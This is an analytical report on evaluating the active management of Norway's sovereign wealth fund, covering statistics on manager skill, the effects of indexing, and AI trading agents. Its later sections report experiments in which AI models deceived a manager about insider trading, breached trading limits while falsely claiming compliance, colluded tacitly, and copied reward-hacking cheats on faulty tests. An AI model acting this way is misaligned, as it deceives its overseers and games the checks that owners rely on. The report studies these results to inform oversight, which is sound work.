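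In their 2022 review, Bauer, Christiansen and Døskeland were sceptical of judging performance with factor models. The result depends on which factors the reviewer includes, the fund's exposures change over time, and a manager can't always buy the factors at the assumed cost. These are good reasons not to base a bonus on α, but they matter less when the models are used to find out what could make many positions lose money at once, a use that would have helped in 2007.

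In the latest review, *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)*, Døskeland and Sjuve (2025) find that active management had added NOK 611 billion before costs and NOK 402 billion after costs by the end of 2024.

| | 1998–2024 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active return before costs, per year | 0.27 points | 0.24 points |
| Active return after costs, per year | 0.19 points | 0.20 points |
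| Tracking error | 0.63 points | 0.47 points |
| Information ratio before costs | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Information ratio after costs | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| p-value before costs | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| p-value after costs | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The information ratio is the average active return divided by the tracking error. None of the average active returns is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, the fund would have been about NOK 400 billion smaller if it had followed the index. The owner cannot tell from the p-values whether to expect more such gains.

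The large totals need some care because Døskeland and Sjuve let each month's gain grow at the benchmark's return from then on. This is the right way to calculate how much larger the fund is today. *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2026), a presentation to the ministry, also shows the simple sum of the monthly gains, NOK 245 billion before costs and NOK 167 billion after. From 2021 to 2024 the compounded total before costs rose by NOK 318 billion, while the simple sum rose by NOK 82 billion. Most of the increase in those four years was therefore market growth on gains NBIM had made earlier.

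Most of the data for the latest review came from NBIM. Ang worked on the first two reviews and Døskeland on the last two. Experience makes a reviewer quicker, but a parliament should insist on at least one new lead reviewer each time, since people seldom look hard for faults in their own earlier conclusions.

### Property and top-level allocation

Døskeland and Sjuve are most critical of the fund's property investments. From 2017 to 2024 the property portfolio returned 2.77 percent a year after costs, while the shares and bonds that NBIM sold to pay for it would have returned 5.58 percent. The gap had cost the fund about NOK 135 billion by the end of 2024.

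They split the shortfall by comparing both figures with a global property index. The index returned 0.87 percentage points a year less than the shares and bonds, and NBIM's portfolio returned 1.83 points less than the index. Costs accounted for about 0.1 points. The split is rough, because the index relies on other investors' valuations of buildings, while NBIM also owned shares in property companies. But it suggests that NBIM's choices within property contributed more to the shortfall than the decision to own property.

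Norges Bank has told the ministry that it is not satisfied with these results. It had concentrated its property investments in offices and shops in a few cities, and then working from home and online shopping changed both markets. This explanation is more useful than a statistical test, because the p-value for property's active return is about 0.5, so a test alone can't distinguish poor judgement from bad luck here either.

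It is also unclear who should answer for the loss. Døskeland and Sjuve believe nobody is clearly responsible, because the Executive Board makes some of the main allocation decisions and delegates the rest. They recommend publishing the intermediate index as an extra step. This would help, as long as the fund also keeps publishing the comparison with the shares and bonds it sold. CPP Investments' change of benchmark shows how a benchmark closer to the portfolio can hide the manager's largest decision.

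Døskeland and Sjuve also criticise decisions by NBIM's leadership to hold fewer shares than the index. These decisions had gained about NOK 15 billion by around 2021, but by the end of 2024 they showed a cumulative loss of NOK 21 billion. Holding fewer shares resembles buying insurance against a crash, and Døskeland and Sjuve argue that a fund with such a long horizon should be selling that insurance. Their argument about the horizon is more convincing than the four years of losses, because a rising market makes any such position look bad.

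The criticism applies to only some of NBIM's allocation decisions. Positions on interest rates did well, and by Norges Bank's figures, allocation decisions outside property and infrastructure added 0.16 percentage points a year over the five years to September 2025.

### Why 0.12 and 0.24 are both correct

The ministry reports that the manager has beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year over 20 years. Norges Bank reports 0.24 percentage points a year since 1998. The main difference is that the ministry's period leaves out 1998–2005.

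An average of 0.24 points a year over almost 28 years adds up to about 6.7 points. The last 20 years, at 0.12 points a year, account for 2.4 of those. The remaining 4.3 points must come from the first eight years, or about 0.5 points a year. The 2008 annual report gives nearly the same answer. The fund was 0.04 points a year behind over the 11 years from 1998, but 1.41 points a year behind over the last three, so it must have been almost 0.5 points a year ahead in the first eight.

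The 20-year figure is probably the better guide to the future, since NBIM made the early gains with a much smaller fund that could trade more easily. But the 20-year figure gives 2008 more weight. A parliament should ask for both figures and be suspicious if anyone offers only one.

A separate disagreement concerns costs. Norges Bank argues that its return before management costs is a good measure of value added, because a passive fund would have costs too. It estimates that it beat a realistic passive fund by 0.24 points a year up to the end of 2024. Døskeland and Sjuve assume that income from lending securities would cover a passive fund's costs, and estimate 0.19 points. The difference of 0.05 points is worth about NOK 11 billion a year at the fund's present size.

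### How many years it takes to recognise skill

A t-statistic is an average divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. If one year's result is independent of the next, the t-statistic equals the information ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. For a manager with an information ratio of 0.4, the number of years needed is:

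(2 / 0.4)² = 25

Even then, half of such managers would fall short of 2 because of bad luck. An owner who wanted an 80 percent chance of recognising the skill would have to wait about 50 years. The table shows how often a manager this good would be behind the benchmark, if returns follow a normal distribution:

| Years of results | Expected t-statistic | Chance of trailing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
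| 1 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2% |

An owner who dismissed every manager with a negative four-year result would therefore lose about one in five of these skilled managers at each review and keep half of those with no skill.

The GPFG's own record contains less information than its length suggests, because each month's active return tended to resemble the previous month's, with a correlation of 0.45 over the whole period. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra month between returns, the number of years needed grows by a factor of (1 + 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 2.6, which turns 25 years into 66. The same adjustment explains why 27 years with an information ratio of 0.42 were not enough. It lowers the t-statistic from 2.2 under the simple formula to about 1.3, in line with the p-value of 0.20.

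Some individual strategies are easier to judge. NBIM earned 0.25–0.30 points a year from 2013 to 2024 by following the bond index cheaply while exploiting small price differences, and these returns varied so little that the p-value is below 0.01. This is the best statistical evidence of skill in the review, but the data for separate strategies begin in 2013 and so leave out the financial crisis, and the fund's record looked just as significant at the end of 2007.

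### A procedure to agree before the next loss

A review has to examine the manager's decisions, because the owner can conclude little from results alone. The owner should write the review procedure into the mandate while nobody is under attack.

A review needs a trigger, such as the fund falling behind its benchmark by more than twice the expected annual tracking error over any period of up to 12 months. The expected tracking error was 0.37 percentage points at the end of 2025, so the trigger would be a shortfall of 0.74 points, or about NOK 157 billion. The same rule would have started a review by March 2008. It should also apply to gains, since a manager who is far ahead may have taken a risk that the owner doesn't know about.

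A slow loss might not trigger this review. Property, for example, cost the fund only about 0.13 points a year over the past five years. So the owner should also review any strategy that is behind its own benchmark after, say, four years.

An outside firm should then calculate the return from the custodians' records. The ministry already received an independent calculation in 2008, which Mercer's *Norwegian Government Pension Fund* describes. The firm should separate the benchmark's loss from the manager's and break down the manager's loss by strategy. The reviewers can compare each large loss with what the manager wrote when it took the position, and run a factor regression using factors fixed in advance.

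The mandate should also say what follows from each finding:

| What the reviewers find | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| The benchmark caused the loss | Keeps the manager and discusses the level of risk at the next scheduled review |
| A risk the manager had disclosed turned out badly | Keeps the position if the original reasons still hold |
| Several strategies shared a risk that nobody had reported | Limits that risk and replaces the method that missed it |
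| A strategy never had a convincing rationale | Closes it, even if it made money |
| The manager broke a rule or gave false figures | Takes disciplinary action |

Most of the manager's losses in 2008 belong in the third row. The top-level decisions to hold fewer shares may belong in the fourth.

During the review, the fund should keep following its rebalancing rule, and neither the ministry nor the manager should change the equity share. Six months is a reasonable deadline for the report. The ministry should publish it together with the manager's reply, and the finance committee should question both the manager and the reviewers before the Storting votes on any change to the mandate.

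## Testing whether market prices still support an index mandate

Tracking error, overlap and active return all compare the manager with an index, and the weights in a market-weighted index come from share prices. *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani, 2026) shows that a fund that tracks such an index exactly owns the same fraction of every company. The GPFG owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. If it held exactly that fraction of every company, it would own the same share of a badly run bank as of a well-run one.

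The fund still has more money in the better bank, but only because other investors have studied both banks and pushed their prices apart. A parliament with an index mandate relies on that research without paying for it. The arrangement could fail if too few investors did the research, or if the fund became so large that its own trades set the prices.

### Why research has to pay

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) analyses a market in which investors can pay to learn something about a share's future value. Those who don't pay see only the price and try to infer from it what the others know. They can't do this perfectly, because the supply of shares also varies at random, so a price may have risen only because fewer shares were for sale.

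Without that random variation, the price would reveal everything the informed investors had paid to learn. Each of them could then stop paying and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and somebody could profit by starting again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to gather. The market settles where prices are wrong by just enough for trading profits to cover the cost of research, which they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

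In theory, indexing need not make prices less informative, because when some investors give up research, the rest have more to gain from it. In the original model, extra random trading attracts just enough new research to leave prices as informative as before. Real investors may respond less fully, because they need time, staff and their clients' permission to change strategy.

### How much money follows an index

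Index funds held 16 percent of the US stock market in 2021, but many pension funds and other institutions copy an index without buying an index fund. Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, estimated the combined holdings of both groups from trading on the days when companies enter or leave an index. Investors who track the index closely have to trade those companies' shares at the closing price. If a new company has an index weight of 0.05 percent and investors trade $2.5 billion of its shares at the close, about $5 trillion must be tracking the index.

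Their estimate was 33.5 percent of the market, including the parts of active portfolios that follow an index. Sammon said in a podcast interview, Rational Reminder's *Episode 322*, that adding the indices used by the fund company Vanguard would raise it to 38.5 percent. Estimates based on different companies joining an index on the same day were very similar, which would be unlikely if much of the trading had another cause.

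The share is probably higher now. Index funds grew from 28 to 53 percent of the assets in US long-term funds between January 2016 and January 2026, according to *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (2026). Becker and colleagues identified index investors from their holdings and found that these investors owned 16.9 percent of the world's stock market at the end of 2023, up from 3.0 percent in early 2004.

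### What indexing has done to prices

If investors research a company well, its share price should move towards the right level before the company publishes its results. Sammon (2025) found in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* that the growth of index funds over 30 years had reduced the amount of information in prices before such announcements by about a quarter of its average level.

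One of the measures covers the 22 trading days before the results. If a share rises 4 percent in those days and a total of 5 percent by the end of the announcement day, it scores 1.04/1.05, or 0.99. If it rises only 1 percent beforehand and the total is the same, it scores 0.96. Slides Sammon presented in 2022 also link a 15-point rise in index funds' ownership to about 1.7 fewer analyst forecasts per company, from an average of 8.6.

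Index funds may simply own more of the companies whose results are hard to predict. To rule this out, Sammon compared companies that joined the S&P 500 with others of similar size in the same industry, and companies that moved between two Russell indices with others near the dividing line. The effect remained. But these moves changed index funds' ownership by only about 1 percentage point, so applying the results to a 15-point rise is a large extrapolation.

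Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2024), in *How Competitive is the Stock Market?*, asked how far other investors make up for those who stop responding to prices. They measured each investor's elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the investor cuts a holding when its price rises by 1 percent. Because an investor faces different competitors in different shares, they could compare its elasticity across them. Investors traded more aggressively where others were less responsive, but this made up for only two-thirds of the loss. A 32 percent fall in active investing over 20 years therefore lowered the market's elasticity by 11 percent, which means that the same order moves the price further.

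The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen applied the idea to the whole stock market. They estimated that moving one dollar into shares raises the market's total value by about five dollars, because many institutions keep a roughly fixed proportion of their money in shares. Suppose a fund always holds 70 percent in shares and their prices rise by 1 percent. The fund's total value rises by 0.7 percent, so it sells only about 0.3 percent of its shares. If every investor followed this rule, a 1 percent increase in demand would raise prices by 1/0.3, or about 3.3 percent. A mandate like Norway's, which also waits for the mix to drift before rebalancing, similarly makes demand for shares a little less responsive to price.

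Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2025) argue in *Passive investing and the rise of mega-firms* that money flowing into index funds also raises the largest companies' share prices by more than others', especially if they were already overpriced. Correcting the overpricing means betting against a giant company whose share price has become more volatile, which many investors decide not to do. Investment News' *Index weight gain flows to fat cat companies study finds* summarises the evidence from 25 years of flows into S&P 500 funds. In quarters with high inflows, the largest companies beat the index, and afterwards their volatility rose twice as much as that of smaller companies. This timing is weaker evidence than Sammon's comparisons, because good news about large companies could both raise their prices and attract money to the funds.

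### Reasons to doubt the damage

Other findings are more reassuring. Greenwood and Sammon (2024) found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an average of 7.4 percent in the 1990s but by less than 1 percent over the past decade, although far more money now follows the index. In the podcast, Sammon cautioned that traders now predict the changes and buy months earlier, so part of the effect may have moved to a period the study doesn't cover. He added that many new members come from an index of medium-sized companies, and the funds tracking that index sell the shares just as S&P 500 funds buy them.

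*The Value of Information* (2026) cites research showing that share prices have become more informative since the 1960s, especially for large growth companies. It also finds that private information about shares is worth surprisingly little, which could mean that prices already reflect most of it. Koijen found no effect of indexing on how well prices reflect later profits. That result and Sammon's can both be right, because Koijen looked at periods of up to five years and Sammon looked at a few weeks. The longer period matters more to an owner who holds shares for decades.

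Indexing might even make prices more informative. Buss and Sundaresan argue in *More Risk, More Information* that it makes capital cheaper for companies, which then take more risks, and that this gives active investors more reason to study them.

Supporters of indexing also reply that a small group of well-informed investors may be enough to keep prices accurate, which is plausible at present levels of indexing. In Haddad and colleagues' model, the market would keep 80 percent of its elasticity even if half of all shares belonged to investors who ignored prices. But the remaining investors need money as well as knowledge. If they think a company is overpriced, they can sell the shares they own and then borrow more to sell, often from index funds. A very large fund that refused to lend its shares would make overpricing harder to correct.

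### Old shares and new capital

When one investor buys existing shares from another, the company gets no money. The share price still influences what the company does, because managers learn from it and a low price can attract a takeover. But new capital comes from share issues, loans, and the profits that companies keep and invest. An index fund that buys only existing shares can leave most decisions about where that capital goes to others.

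In practice, index funds often buy new shares indirectly. Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, divided American shareholders and companies into ten groups and examined who supplied the shares that index funds bought from 2002 to 2021. Companies were the largest suppliers. When index funds bought 1 percent of a company's shares, the company typically issued about 0.98 percent, according to Sammon in the podcast. That average counts every company equally and includes shares issued to employees. The largest companies often bought back shares instead, though they bought back fewer when index funds were buying more.

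Index rules therefore already influence which companies can raise money cheaply. The effect is modest as long as other investors decide what new shares are worth, but it would be much larger if the index fund were the main buyer.

### A fund that owns 2, 30 or 80 percent of the market

Let *s* be the fund's share of the market. The return on a market-weighted index is *s* times the fund's return plus (1 − *s*) times the return of all other investors. Subtracting it from the fund's return gives:

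active return = (1 − *s*) × (fund's return − other investors' return)

The larger the fund, the more the benchmark consists of the fund itself. To estimate how the market's elasticity changes, let α be the fraction of shares whose owners still respond to prices, and χ the strength of their reaction when others stop. Haddad and colleagues estimate χ at about 3, and their formula simplifies to:

remaining elasticity = α(1 + χ) / (1 + αχ)

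The table assumes that the fund ignores prices when choosing between companies and that everyone else responds to them, so α is 1 − *s*. The tracking-error row assumes that the gap between the fund's return and other investors' has a volatility of 2 percentage points. The last row uses the earlier rebalancing example, in which share prices fall by 20 percent and the fund has to increase its shareholding by 7.5 percent.

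| | Fund owns 2% | Fund owns 30% | Fund owns 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's remaining elasticity | 99.5% | 90% | 50% |
| Effect of an order that would once have moved a price by 1% | 1.005% | 1.11% | 2% |
| Measured tracking error | 1.96 points | 1.40 points | 0.40 points |
| Lowest possible overlap with the index | 2% | 30% | 80% |
| Rebalancing purchase, as a share of what others own | 0.15% | 3.2% | 30% |

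The elasticity figures for 80 percent are only a rough guide, since no market in the data came close to that level. They are also on the high side. If a third of the other investors' shares also belonged to indexers, the remaining elasticity would be 38 percent.

The third and fourth rows follow from simple arithmetic and are more troubling. The same behaviour that breaks Norway's 1.25-point limit when the fund owns 2 or 30 percent of the market uses less than a third of the limit when it owns 80 percent. The requirement of 60 percent overlap with the index also stops working, because any portfolio the fund chose would make up at least 80 percent of the index. The manager could make large mistakes in choosing companies and still appear to follow the market closely.

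The owner could partly fix the measure by comparing the fund only with other investors' holdings. This would work fairly well if the fund held 30 percent of the market. At 80 percent, the comparison would depend on a small group of investors trading at prices that the fund's own orders had moved. If the fund bought more of a company, the price would rise and the fund would report a gain on all the shares it already held, though it could never sell them all at that price.

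New listings would be easy to exploit. Suppose a company's owners offer shares worth $5 billion for $10 billion, and the rules oblige the fund to buy its usual fraction. Nobody else wants the shares at that price, so the owners' associates buy the rest to keep the price up. If the fund owns 2 percent of the market, the associates need $9.8 billion and the fund overpays by $0.1 billion. If it owns 80 percent, they need $2 billion and the fund overpays by $4 billion.

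Rebalancing would also become impractical, since other investors would have to sell the fund 30 percent of their shares during a crash. A parliament whose fund owned most of the market would need to judge the manager mainly by the profits, dividends and investments of the companies the fund financed. It would also need people to assess those companies independently, and would have to protect those assessors from the political pressure that index funds help to avoid.

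Norway is far from this point. The GPFG may not hold more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company, so it could not reach 30 percent of the market unless the ministry changed the mandate. Parliament should treat any proposal to raise that limit substantially as a decision about whether to keep relying on an index.

### Signs an owner could monitor

Døskeland and Sjuve take the growth of indexing as a reason why patient active managers may find more mispriced shares. If they are right, a manager's success could itself be a sign of weaker prices, but the earlier arithmetic on skill shows how long that would take to detect. Some other measures respond sooner:

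| What to measure | What would be worrying |
|---|---|
| The fund's share of freely traded shares, by country | It approaches 10 percent in several markets |
| How far prices move when the fund trades | Orders of the same relative size move prices further each year |
| The part of a share's yearly volatility that falls on days when results come out | It rises most for companies with many index investors |
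| Analysts' forecasts per company | They fall most for the same companies |
| Trading at the close on days when indices change | It makes up a growing part of the year's trading |
| Profits of newly listed companies, compared with forecasts at listing | Companies that quickly enter an index disappoint more often than others |

The owner should compare companies that have many index investors with companies that have few, because a trend across the whole market may have other causes. Raw totals can also mislead. Markets Media's *Record Nasdaq Closing Cross Volume in Russell Reconstitution* (2026) reports that investors traded a record $334 billion in Nasdaq's closing auction on the day the Russell indices changed in June 2026, but higher share prices alone can produce a record in dollars.

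The ministry could ask the academics who review the manager every four years to publish these measures too. The fund can supply its trading costs, but the reviewers should recalculate them from the order records, since a manager that wants to keep growing has a reason to understate how much its trades move prices.

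## Judging how AI managers behave under limits

NBIM uses AI throughout the fund's management, but people still make the investment decisions. The GPFG therefore can't show how an AI manager would behave under a mandate, and most of the useful evidence comes from experiments with simulated markets and programming tasks.

### What AI does at NBIM

In May 2026, Bache told the Storting's finance committee that AI had become an increasingly important tool for managing the fund. She said it must be used responsibly and that malicious actors could use it too. Tangen then told the committee that all 680 employees use AI daily and that more than half use coding tools. The specialist AI team has only ten people, according to NTB's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026), so employees whose main job is something else probably build many of the tools.

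Norges Bank Investment Management says its uses of AI include researching companies, preparing for meetings, predicting changes to the index and generating signals for investment decisions. AI also helps traders decide when to trade. The fund processes about 98 percent of its transactions fully automatically, but that figure does not cover decisions about what to buy.

In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) began using language models to screen every company on its first day in the share portfolio. Within 24 hours, the models flag possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff always review the information before making a decision. NBIM reports that it sold its shares in several companies before other investors reacted to the risks. To judge the screening, an owner would also need to know how many warnings were false and how many companies with such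 problems the models missed.

In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026), the fund's head of AI, Stian Kirkeberg, says he expects AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to eventually make some limited decisions while people monitor them. The fund has not taken that step because the tools still make errors. In *A fund for future generations*, its strategy for 2026–2028, Norges Bank Investment Management aims to halve manual processes but promises that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it".

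The benefits so far are hard to measure. Tangen told the Storting that trading costs had fallen by 30 percent, or NOK 4.8 billion, between 2023 and 2025, while the saving is NOK 5.8 billion in NBIM's report on the period. Both figures include savings from other causes, such as reorganised trading teams and better market conditions. The productivity gain of more than 20 percent comes from a survey in which employees assessed their own use of AI.

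A third figure, 213,000 working hours saved, appeared in marketing by Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models that NBIM uses. *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also quoted Tangen calling Claude indispensable. NBIM's head of communications, Line Aaltvedt, admitted that the fund had not considered the request thoroughly enough and should have declined it. Hans Petter Graver, a law professor, warned that Tangen's endorsement could create a conflict of interest when the fund next buys AI services.

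If the 213,000 hours refer to one year, they amount to about 313 hours per employee, or 18 percent of a working year of 1,700 hours. This is so close to the survey result that the hours figure may be the survey estimate converted into hours. A ministry deciding whether to give AI more authority should not count the two as separate evidence.

### Why past returns are weak evidence

People who sell AI trading systems usually cite a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past prices. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) examines 18 studies of trading agents built on language models and assesses whether their reported returns support claims about real investing. These agents can learn about the test period in more ways than older trading programs can. A model trained on text from 2025 has probably read which companies did well in 2024. If a researcher asks it to invest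 as though it were January 2024, it may pick those companies from memory.

Live results avoid this problem, but even a good manager needs decades of them to provide convincing evidence of skill. AI companies replace their models within months, so a model would be out of use long before the owner could judge its skill.

Testing whether a model keeps to its limits is easier than testing a human manager, because a researcher can put the model in the same situation thousands of times. But researchers have neglected the records that an auditor would need afterwards. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) sorts studies of oversight methods by the stage of investment and the stage of a system's life they cover. It finds the fewest on record-keeping and on audit, incident review and examination by supervisors.

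### Whether trading models keep explicit limits

In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave the language model GPT-4 a simulated share portfolio and put it under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about a coming merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Because the researchers built the scenario to produce pressure, the experiment showed that such behaviour was possible but did not measure how common it would be in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

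In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ordinary trading rules. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. Prices jumped about 15 percent on day 4 and fell suddenly by about as much on day 7, which tested limits on trading after large price moves. Other rules banned short selling, capped borrowing or stopped the model from selling shares on the day it bought them. The rules, the model's stated goal and its appetite for risk varied between sessions. A conventional program checked every order and blocked those that broke a rule or that the account couldn't cover.

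| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders blocked, average over all sessions | 8.9% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Sessions in which the model placed no order | 42.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| Orders blocked, average over sessions with orders | 15.5% | 12.9% | 22.8% |
| Blocked with a cautious instruction | 3.2% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Blocked with an aggressive instruction | 14.6% | 13.7% | 28.8% |

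The third row follows from the first two. Luo and colleagues counted a session without orders as one with no breaches, which makes a model that often does nothing look better. When those sessions are excluded, Astra has a higher breach rate than Claude Fable. A mandate that rewarded the fewest blocked orders would have a similar flaw, since a manager could score well by hardly trading.

Some breaches were partly due to the standard instructions, which left out details such as how many shares the account had bought that day. But when Luo and colleagues supplied the missing information, the breach rate was still 7.8 percent for Astra and 12.3 percent for Claude Fable. In an earlier test, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4 percent, far above the 10 percent limit. It then ordered a sale at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule. A model's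 correct explanation of a limit is therefore poor evidence that the model will keep to it.

All three models also broke more rules when the instructions made profit the only goal. The instructions said that the model's bonus depended entirely on profit and that it should push every boundary. An owner can recreate some of a human manager's bad incentives by writing them into the instructions, even though an AI model has no salary to protect. The size of the effect is uncertain because the different instructions came with different price paths.

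The experiment included no human traders, so the results can't show whether people would have done better. Real markets rarely move by 15 percent twice in ten days, so breaches might be much less common in ordinary trading.

### Language models as compliance checkers

Luo and colleagues also asked language models whether each of 256 orders from DeepSeek V4 Pro's sessions should go through. The conventional program had blocked half of these orders. The table shows how many of the blocked orders the models wrongly approved.

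| Checker | Rules, account and order | With the trader's explanation | With the explanation and an instruction to check each limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The trader's explanation more than doubled Claude Fable's errors, and the instruction to check each limit removed most of them. The effects on the other models were too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Fable approved every permitted order in these tests, so it did not do well just by rejecting everything.

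All the wrongly approved orders broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, and checking those limits requires arithmetic on the state of the account. A conventional program can do this easily, so a ministry has little reason to use a language model for it. A language model might be more useful for clauses that require judgement, but this experiment did not test any.

The models did worse at spotting market manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can trade. Kimi K3 found 91.7 percent of the manipulated trades, but only 59.5 percent of the trades it flagged were manipulated. Half the trades in the test were manipulated, so it must also have flagged roughly 60 percent of the innocent ones. In a real market, where manipulation is rare, nearly all of its warnings would be false. A simple statistical model did much better overall, though it had the advantage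 of training on 900 labelled examples.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Several managers can each obey their own limits and still harm the market together. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs had private information about a share's value and learned from the profits from their earlier orders. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less on their information than competing traders would, which raised their profits.

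An example shows why traders can profit from holding back. Suppose a share is worth 10 kroner more than its price, only two traders know this, and every unit they buy raises the price by 1 krone. Each trader's profit is the number of units they buy times the remaining gap between value and price.

| | Units bought by A and B | Price rise | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
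| Both hold back | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5.00 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| Only A holds back | 2.5 and 3.75 | 6.25 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues found that their programs came to hold back in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively for a while, which made buying more unprofitable. In others, they shared a flaw in how they learned. When a large order lost money through bad luck, they avoided large orders afterwards, even though these would have paid off on average.

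When the traders in the example hold back, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way. An index fund buys at those prices, so it would suffer even if its own manager took no part. Tracking error and the other limits in a mandate can't detect the problem, because they measure one fund at a time. Competition law usually requires an agreement, which these programs never made.

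The result comes from simple learning programs that could practise against each other for a very long time in a simulated market. Similar behaviour may be harder to learn in real markets, which have more traders, changing conditions and people who can step in. It would also be harder to prove there.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fund the size of the GPFG would probably use many AI agents that share information about their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used programming problems to test how such sharing affects cheating. Each problem came with tests for the agent's code, one of which was wrong. If the correct answer was 4, for example, the faulty test might expect 5. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the error. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected,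 a form of specification gaming that the instructions forbade.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

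A cheat also spread after a checker had caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, while the cheat itself shows other agents a method that works. Agents can still see that method when the cheat is rejected or its acceptance is reversed.

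Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours. The proportion that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the proportion reached only 12 percent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem in these networks, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

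Something similar could happen at a fund. One agent might use the twelve-month grace period in Norway's oil ban to buy more of a reclassified producer. If the order passed the pre-trade check, other agents could see the purchase in a shared record and copy it. The experiments did not test this or any other investment limit.

The programming tasks were also unusual because no honest solution could pass the faulty test. An investment manager can always meet a tracking-error limit by moving closer to the index, but may have no honest way to beat the index this year. The experiments are therefore probably more relevant to scores and bonuses than to limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases, so it is unclear how often one would arise by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have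 spread between agents, but the strength of the effect is unclear.

### Models that kept the rules

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases. It never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, had copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues. The difference between the two Claude models could be real progress, but the two studies used different tasks.

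Newer models did not always cheat less. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1, from 17 to 58 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, which is from the same generation as Terra. A parliament therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its manager more reliable, or that two models from one company will behave alike.

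It is also too early to conclude that AI managers keep rules better or worse than people. Evidence from mutual funds and hedge funds shows that human managers game their limits too, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Vaid gave the same tasks to people. A fair comparison would put experienced portfolio managers and AI models through identical sessions, with the same goals and information.

A perfect score also establishes less than it may seem to. If a model cheated in 3.5 percent of such cases, it would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through 84 of them without cheating once:

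0.965⁸⁴ = 0.05

To rule out a breach rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 cases without a breach. NBIM settles about 473,000 trades a year, so even that rate could mean about 470 attempted breaches if every trade carried the same risk.

Testing on this scale is realistic for AI, since Vaid's experiments covered more than 20,000 agents. No owner could put a human manager through 3,000 versions of the same temptation. But the result would apply only to the model, instructions and shared records tested, and changing any of them could alter the behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when an added sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty team record cheated in 4 of 68.

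## Rewriting the mandate for an AI manager

The GPFG's mandate requires Norges Bank to seek "the highest possible return after costs" within its limits. People have always carried out this instruction, and they know without being told that the ministry does not want them to rig a small market to earn a little more. A mandate for an AI manager would have to spell out more of this and provide for cases its drafters overlooked.

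### Gaps that people fill

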